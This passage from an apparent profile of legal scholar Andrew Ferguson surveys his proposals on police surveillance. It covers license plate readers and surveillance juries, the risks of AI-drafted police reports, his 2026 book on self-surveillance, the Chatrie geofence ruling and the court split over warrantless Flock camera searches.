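The last of these is partly a criticism of his own earlier work. In 2017, he wanted police departments to settle nine issues before buying predictive software, and those issues were mostly technocratic.

Automated license plate readers photograph every passing car and store the plate, time and place. Under Ferguson's tyrant test, a city could not install them until an elected body had passed a law specifically allowing them. The law would have to include written limits, training, audits and a check for racial disparities, both before the cameras went up and afterward.

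The neighborhood would then have its own vote. Ferguson imagines a "surveillance jury" modeled on the grand jury, with 23 residents picked at random and advised by lawyers and technical experts. If they refused, their decision would stand even if the city council was in favor, unless they later changed their minds. One neighborhood might therefore have cameras while the next did not. The idea builds on his first book. Unanswered summonses would be a problem here too.

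If the jurors approved, the cameras could record everyone. Ferguson accepts this because police could not show probable cause for each photograph, so requiring it would amount to a ban. He would instead require a warrant when police want to search the database. After a bank robbery, a detective would have to show a judge probable cause that the crime had happened and that the getaway car's plate was likely to be in the database. A detective who merely wondered which cars had been near a protest would not get a warrant. People whose records police misused could sue for damages before a local jury, and the law would remove the immunity that normally protects officials.

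Ferguson would also protect some information from police even when they have a warrant. He cites as precedent *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), in which an English court condemned a search of a government critic's private papers. Modern equivalents might include documents on a home computer or the questions a person asks a smart speaker. He admits that it is difficult to say where this protection should end and that police would hate it.

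Ferguson largely concedes the obvious objection that the test would forbid useful tools. He expects delay, inconsistent decisions and many lawsuits, and he predicts that opponents will use the oversight rules as weapons. He calls the complaint that police innovation would stagnate "accurate" and says the drawbacks are worth accepting, but he does not estimate how large they would be. They could be considerable for license plate readers, which police commonly use to compare every passing plate with a list of stolen cars and alert an officer at once. If each lookup needs a warrant, police would seem to need a judge's approval for every car on the list, and a thief may have left town before they get it.

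A more damaging objection is that if a tyrant does take power, the plate database will already hold years of everyone's movements, and the tyrant can repeal the warrant requirement or ignore it. Ferguson used similar reasoning earlier in 2021 to support a ban on face tracking, and it is not obvious why plate readers should be treated more leniently. He answers that power spread among legislators, judges, jurors and people with a right to sue is harder to seize than power held by a police department. That is plausible, but it protects people only while those institutions still function. He acknowledges that almost every abolitionist criticism of the other approaches applies to his own, which he calls stronger medicine "but not a cure". He still returned to the idea in his 2026 book.

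### From body-camera audio to police report

Ferguson next turned to police reports, which he had read constantly as a public defender. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, he examined software that drafts these reports from body-camera recordings. He wrote the paper while at American University, and the civil liberties group ACLU (2024) quoted it in December 2024. The *Northwestern University Law Review* published it in October 2025, after he had moved to George Washington University.

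The most prominent product is Draft One, from Axon, the company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras. Products differ, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains. Some interview the officer or work from typed facts, and some analyze video as well. With a tool that works from sound, a report takes shape in four steps, and each can introduce errors:

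1. The officer's camera records the encounter, and the software takes the audio. Anything silent is lost unless somebody describes it aloud.
2. A speech-recognition model turns the audio into a transcript. It can mishear words, and it may do worse with some people's speech than with others'.
3. A large language model, which writes by predicting likely next words, turns the transcript into a narrative. Where the transcript has a gap, the model can fill it with something that reports often contain but that did not happen this time.
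4. The officer adds missing facts, edits the draft and submits it. An officer in a hurry may approve a fluent draft without checking it against memory.

Nobody used AI to draft the police report when Philadelphia police arrested Anthony Lewis in 2021, but the stop shows what a draft based on audio could miss. The cards, the money, the wide-eyed look and the flight would have been almost inaudible, so the officers would have had to add them themselves. A model trained on other police reports might well have added on its own that the block was in a high-crime area.

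Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, a summary for defense lawyers, warns that an AI-written draft can state invented names, dates or actions as fact. It advises lawyers to treat every AI-assisted report as unreliable until they have traced each fact to its source.

Such errors matter because the report is often the only official account of what happened. A prosecutor reads it when deciding what to charge, and a judge may rely on it when deciding whether to hold the defendant before trial. It then influences the plea offer and the sentence, as law professor Mary Fan points out in a Jotwell review of the article. Ferguson was most worried about misdemeanors and minor felonies, where police do little further investigation and grand juries are rarely involved. If the defendant takes a plea, nobody may ever compare the report with the recording. Reports are also a source for the crime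 statistics he had been writing about since 2008, so a model's tendencies could eventually affect which neighborhoods look dangerous.

Ferguson distinguishes two views of what a police report is for. On the narrow view, it is paperwork that moves a case along, so producing it faster is an improvement. On the broader view, it holds officers to account by making them explain why they stopped, searched or hit someone, and they do less of that explaining when they edit a draft written by AI.

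The main argument for the software is that it saves time. Axon advertises it as a way to get officers out from behind their desks, according to the digital rights group EFF. Futurism reported that the company also says it has turned down the model's "creativity dial" so that Draft One does not make things up as ChatGPT can. That setting controls how often a model picks less likely words. Turning it down should reduce wild inventions, but it won't correct transcription errors, and even the most predictable sentence can still be false. Futurism also reported Ferguson's concern that the ease of the tool would make officers less careful writers.

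Researchers gave 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Axon's Draft One, to 92 senior officers who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. According to the ACLU of Oregon, the officers could identify the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who co-wrote the study, said that on objective measures of the text the AI was "better" in a narrow sense. The results are good for Axon on writing quality but less reassuring about supervision, because a sergeant who cannot tell that software wrote a report has no particular reason to check it for the mistakes that software makes.

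The clearest failure so far involved ChatGPT, not Draft One. A federal judge's 223-page ruling described an immigration agent who gave ChatGPT one sentence and several images and asked for a "professional narrative" of an encounter. HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness* reports that use-of-force accounts written this way did not match the body-camera footage. ChatGPT had far less to work from than Draft One, which uses a full transcript, so the case is weak evidence about Draft One's error rate. But the judge could spot the problem only because there was footage to compare with the accounts.

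Outsiders have trouble making that kind of comparison for Draft One. EFF reviewed public records and Axon's manuals and found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the software had written. The ACLU adds that little is known about the models Axon uses or the instructions it gives them. It also points to a conflict of interest, since Axon sells the Tasers that officers use in some of the encounters its software describes. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a brief for prosecutors on which Ferguson commented, also lists inaccuracy and weaker police accountability among the main concerns.

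*Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, by Ferguson, explained that Utah and then California were the first states to regulate these reports, both requiring notice that AI had helped draft them. Axon's software can add a disclosure by default, but some departments had switched it off, which is a good argument for making disclosure a legal duty. Ferguson called on more states to follow and on departments to adopt at least the practices that vendors recommend. He doubted that this would be enough without scrutiny from judges and defense lawyers. With a notice, a defense lawyer knows there may be problems to find, but must still check the report line by line against the recording, which a public defender with a full caseload may not have time to do.

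## George Washington University: the 2026 book on self-surveillance and his present role

GW Law (2025) welcomed Ferguson to its faculty as Professor of Law for the 2025–26 school year. Later in September 2025, GW Law's *Amping Up Tech Law* (2025) listed him among four new professors joining the school's Center for Law and Technology, known as the Bernard Center. In late November 2026, his GW Law profile still listed him as Professor of Law but did not mention the Bernard Center. According to the profile, he teaches criminal law, criminal procedure, evidence and a seminar on police surveillance technology, the same subjects as at American University.

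Ferguson's fourth book begins in a law school classroom, where he asks his students who has used a paper map in the past year. Nobody raises a hand, because they all get directions from a phone or a car. Only one or two know that police can obtain the same records, and nobody offers to give up digital maps. The book's introduction, *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination* (Ferguson, 2026), uses the scene to explain "self-surveillance", his term for the tracking people bring on themselves by using phones, cars, watches and home devices.

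### Three parts

New York University Press published Ferguson's *Your Data Will Be Used Against You* in March 2026. The first part has six chapters on where the data comes from: homes, things, bodies, cities, papers and likes. "Papers" includes emails, search terms and payment records, and "likes" covers social media and the data that apps and brokers collect.

The chapter on cities fits the title least well, because people don't choose police cameras the way they choose a watch. Ferguson argues that the cameras are still self-surveillance, "just mediated by a democratically elected government", because voters elect the governments that buy them. That stretches the term, since a person can leave a watch at home but still has to drive past cameras they voted against.

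The second part covers what he calls the power, privacy and "praxis" problems. Data gives prosecutors more power over everyone, including journalists, protesters and political opponents, although Ferguson expects police to keep concentrating on the poor. It also exposes intimate parts of people's lives. The praxis problems are practical ones, such as inaccurate data, racial bias and programs that confuse correlation with cause. The third part sets out responses by judges, legislators and individuals, and the conclusion returns to his tyrant test.

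### A pacemaker, a camera and a Fitbit

Ferguson's best-known example is an arson investigation. Detectives suspected that a man had burned down his own house for the insurance money. His pacemaker had been sending heartbeat data to his doctor's office, so they got a warrant for the records, which contradicted his story. In an interview with his GW colleague Daniel Solove, published by TeachPrivacy, Ferguson stressed that the detectives had done nothing wrong. They were investigating a possible crime, had a good reason to want the data and got a judge's approval. He still objects to the result, because the man needed the device to stay alive.

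Other cases in the book make the data look more useful. One man killed his wife, and police caught him because his own Google Nest camera had recorded the crime, according to Publishers Weekly's review, *Your Data Will Be Used Against You* (2026). Another man was a murder suspect until his Fitbit indicated that he had been at home and not moving when the victim was killed elsewhere. This kind of alibi is much stronger if the device also recorded a pulse, since a tracker left on a bedside table would show no movement either.

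Ferguson accepts that such data helps catch murderers and clear innocent people, but he objects that police can get the most private records on the same terms as any others.

### A key, not a barrier

A search warrant is the main legal protection for most of this data, and police can get some of it without one. Ferguson thinks warrants are "better thought of as keys to access information" than as barriers. Probable cause is a low standard. The police control all the information in the application, few judges are experts in technology, and some of the magistrates who sign warrants are not lawyers.

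He also gives a reason that would apply even if every judge were excellent. He imagines two students who drive from a state that has criminalized abortion to a clinic in another state. A Google search, the car's navigation system, their phones, license plate readers and toll records all document the trip. A judge deciding on a warrant asks whether there is probable cause to believe that a crime occurred and that the records contain evidence of it, not whether the act should be a crime. If legislators criminalize something new, the warrant process will help enforce that law like any other.

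Warrants had the same limit when the evidence was a letter in a desk, but much of life then left no record. Ferguson writes that before *Roe v. Wade*, most people who ended a pregnancy could do so without leaving a record. An officer could have followed a woman to the clinic, but would have needed to know when she was going. Now police can reconstruct the trip later, or look for a suspect among everyone who searched for a clinic.

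This goes further than most of his earlier proposals. His 2019 and 2021 proposals relied heavily on warrants to control facial recognition and license plate databases, although he already wanted to bar searches of some private papers even with a warrant.

### What he wants judges and legislators to do

Ferguson (2026) listed his proposals in slides for a Privacy Week talk on May 14:

- **Judges** should adopt a "smart" Fourth Amendment that protects "informational security". He would extend its protection of persons, houses, papers and effects to the data that smart versions of them produce. He adds a theory of "digital rummaging", which applies to data the old objection to officers searching freely through people's homes.
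- **Legislators** could pass a "Wiretap Act Like Law" for personal data, which he shortens to WALL. It would presumably demand more than an ordinary warrant, like the wiretap-style warrants he proposed for facial recognition in 2019. He calls this the weak option.
- **Legislators** could instead prohibit police from getting sensitive digital communications at all, with a rule like the privilege that protects what a client tells a lawyer. This is his strong option.

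If legislators passed a wiretap-style law, detectives in the arson case could still get the heartbeat records by showing that they had no other good way to check the man's story. A privilege would bar them from getting the records at all. The man with the Fitbit would lose nothing under a privilege, since people can usually waive one that exists for their benefit.

The Nest recording is a harder case because video from inside a home is among the most private data, but this video showed a killing, and the victim could no longer consent to its release. Ferguson would have to say whether it counts as sensitive. His word "communications" is also a problem because it fits a digital diary or a text message better than a heartbeat, yet he told Solove that he wanted to keep heartbeat data from the police even in a criminal case.

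The slides advise individuals to use secure devices, strengthen their communities, support journalism and vote carefully. They also include a more combative suggestion, "sabotage your data". In the introduction, Ferguson argues that users should be able to control and destroy their own data, and that companies don't need to keep what sensors collect. Deletion would protect people even under a government that ignored warrants.

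### Google's location records at the Supreme Court

Three months after the book came out, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, which arose from the May 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police got a geofence warrant, which starts with a place and a time instead of a suspect, for phones within 150 meters of the building during a one-hour window. Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* recounts that Google returned anonymized data for 19 users, investigators narrowed the list, and Google eventually identified three people. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

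On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location records. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the majority's response to the government's two main arguments. The government argued first that police had obtained only about two hours of data, far less than in *Carpenter*. Justice Elena Kagan replied that two hours can reveal deeply private activities and that the Fourth Amendment does not depend on whether police go "too far". The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

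The justices left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the decision would make no difference to Chatrie, because courts normally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant.

Ferguson called the Chatrie decision "a major win for Fourth Amendment privacy" in CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers ‘major win’ for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling*. The ruling weakens one of his book's complaints, that people lose constitutional protection for data they share with a company. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, came closer to Ferguson's "smart" Fourth Amendment by treating the records as Chatrie's own papers and effects.

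The decision does little to address the book's main argument, because the police in *Chatrie* already had a warrant. They used it to search the records of people they had no reason to suspect, and Chatrie's conviction will probably stand. Ferguson told Scientific American that a warrant can work "less as a shield than a key". The ruling also leaves room for police to buy location data. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told CyberScoop that Congress needed to ban warrantless purchases.

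Google had meanwhile moved users' location histories off its servers and onto their phones, so it would now have nothing to hand over in response to a similar warrant. Alito cited this as a reason the Court should not have taken the case. The change also supports Ferguson's proposal on deletion, since it stopped these searches at Google more completely than the Court did.

### Flock cameras

Flock Safety, a company founded in Georgia in 2017, is the leading American supplier of automated license plate readers. Its cameras record plates and other features, such as a car's make and model. Police can search for one car or every car that passed through an area, and departments across the country can share the results. Norfolk, Virginia, installed 176 cameras in 2023. According to the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, the police chief said it would be hard to drive any distance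 there without passing one.

The legal case for the cameras begins with *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. Flock Safety argues that anyone can see a car in the street and that its alerts report a sighting without following the car continuously. Tokson (2026) reports in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that supporters also cite studies suggesting that plate readers reduce car thefts, as well as other crimes that police have solved with them.

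Tokson also describes many cases of officers using plate readers to stalk women. Torpey (2026) reports in *Judge Calls Flock Search ‘Indiscriminate Mass Surveillance,’ Throws Out Evidence* that the system in Roseville, California, misread the plate in 71 percent of alerts about stolen cars or felonies over two years. Secure Justice, an advocacy group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 93 in August 2026.

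#### Fifty sightings of a Mazda

Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, was watching a highway when a Mazda with a California plate passed. He followed it and looked up the plate in Flock and a similar system. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, though he knew only that the plate was from California then, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). He got more than 50 records of the car's movements over the previous month, including a short trip toward California and back.

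Alaniz then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely. He gave her a warning, then said that quick visits to California were typical of drug traffickers and asked to search the car. Kyle refused, and he detained her until a police dog arrived (Constantin, 2026, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*). The sheriff's office said officers found 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

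On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill ruled that looking up the plate was a search, that Alaniz needed a warrant, and that prosecutors could not use what he found afterward. She called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". She also held that Alaniz had unlawfully detained Kyle to wait for the dog, so an appeals court might uphold the result without ruling on Flock.

Most judges have disagreed with her about the cameras. In January, before *Chatrie*, a federal court upheld Norfolk's network in a decision that Parsi criticizes in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*. In September, a federal judge in California held that a Flock query is not a search. *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants* (Frank, 2026) reports that three other federal rulings in Oklahoma reached the same conclusion and that an Ohio court also decided that police need no warrant.

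In late November Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama directly rejected Hill's reasoning. He wrote that Flock provides "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time" and that he could not speculate about what it might do later (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). "Snapshot" fairly describes a single sighting, but it fits the month of travel that Alaniz saw much less well.

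Tokson thinks the courts are turning against warrantless use of the cameras. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) points out that challengers have almost always lost. More rulings support the second view, but most of those rely on *Knotts*, and higher courts have not yet decided how much of *Knotts* survives *Chatrie*. The Fifth Circuit heard arguments on the subject in early October.

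#### What Ferguson's rules would do

Ferguson told Scientific American that networks with cameras on every corner "create the exact same problem" as phone location records. He said *Chatrie* "plants the seeds" for arguments that police might need warrants for other kinds of mass surveillance. He was speaking about camera networks in general and did not name Flock. Under the approach in his 2021 article, which deals with plate readers directly, police would need a warrant to search the database.

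Under that rule, Alaniz could not have searched for the Mazda, because he had nothing to show a judge. This is a good argument for warrants, and it somewhat undercuts Ferguson's description of them as keys. A warrant requirement can stop an officer who is only curious, but it does much less to protect someone police already have grounds to investigate, as in the pacemaker case.

The abortion example also has a rough parallel. In May 2025, Texas authorities looking for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal. The local sheriff told the news site 404 Media that her family feared she was bleeding to death and that officers wanted to get her to a hospital. If so, the case is also an example of why police value the camera network, though they could use the same search to find a suspect.

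Torpey cites a 404 Media report that officers run more than 100,000 warrantless Flock searches a month. If warrants were required, judges could not carefully review nearly that many requests, so police would have to give up most of these searches, including some that solve crimes.

#### Always a search, or never

Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar at Stanford, argues that the only coherent options for judges are to treat the use of cameras on public roads as always a search or never a search. He made the argument in a lecture that Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* presents as a podcast episode. Kerr expects most people to want a rule somewhere in between, but he thinks judges would find any such rule awkward to apply.

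One compromise would depend on how many cameras a town has, but police could then stay just under the limit. Another would allow individual sightings but treat combining them as a search. Kerr objects that connecting pieces of information used to be considered good police work, and that nobody can say when the combination becomes a search. *Chatrie* also makes a time limit harder to defend, since the majority refused to exempt two hours of phone data for being brief. Kerr predicts that courts will divide sharply and move toward the extremes.

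This is a problem for Ferguson's older account of the case law. In his 2019 testimony to Congress, he expected the justices to look at how much a technology tracked, combined and stored, which is the kind of sliding scale that Kerr thinks judges will struggle to use. Hill's opinion has the same weakness if it depends on the number of sightings, because there were more than 50 in that case and the next may have five.

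His proposals for legislators are less open to Kerr's objection. A legislature can set an arbitrary limit, such as deleting plate records after a fixed number of days, without deriving it from the Constitution. It can also let police check for stolen cars while requiring a warrant for travel histories. If Kerr is right that judges have no good middle option, people who want one will have to ask legislators for it, as Ferguson has done since 2019.

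### Reviews and public role

Reviewers liked the book. Publishers Weekly called it "illuminating", and Solove, a colleague of Ferguson's, called it "wonderful". The fullest assessment is J. B. Branch's *Incriminating Ourselves*, in Issues in Science and Technology. Branch, who has worked for more than a decade on criminal justice reform, AI governance and privacy policy, praises Ferguson for acknowledging the benefits of surveillance technology and telling memorable stories. One is about a man accused of stealing construction equipment who allegedly took his phone along, looked up what the equipment was worth and later photographed himself with stacks of cash.

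Branch thinks Ferguson should have said more about how well judges understand technology and how to train them, since many of the book's remedies depend on judges. Ferguson points out that judges are not technologists, but a "smart" Fourth Amendment would give them harder questions to answer. The book's advice to "sabotage your data" is memorable, but Branch's larger complaint is that readers get little practical help with reducing their own exposure, such as which privacy settings to change or how to opt out of data brokers.

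The book has made Ferguson more visible outside law schools. On August 2, John Oliver cited it in an episode of HBO's *Last Week Tonight* about police surveillance technology. Ferguson thanked Oliver for presenting its ideas in a "brilliant, cutting, and comedic manner", according to GW Law's *Last Week Tonight With John Oliver Features Book* (2026). In September he was the guest speaker at an International Monetary Fund session on the data people's devices collect about them, according to a GW Law announcement. NPR and the Guardian have also quoted him in their coverage of Flock.
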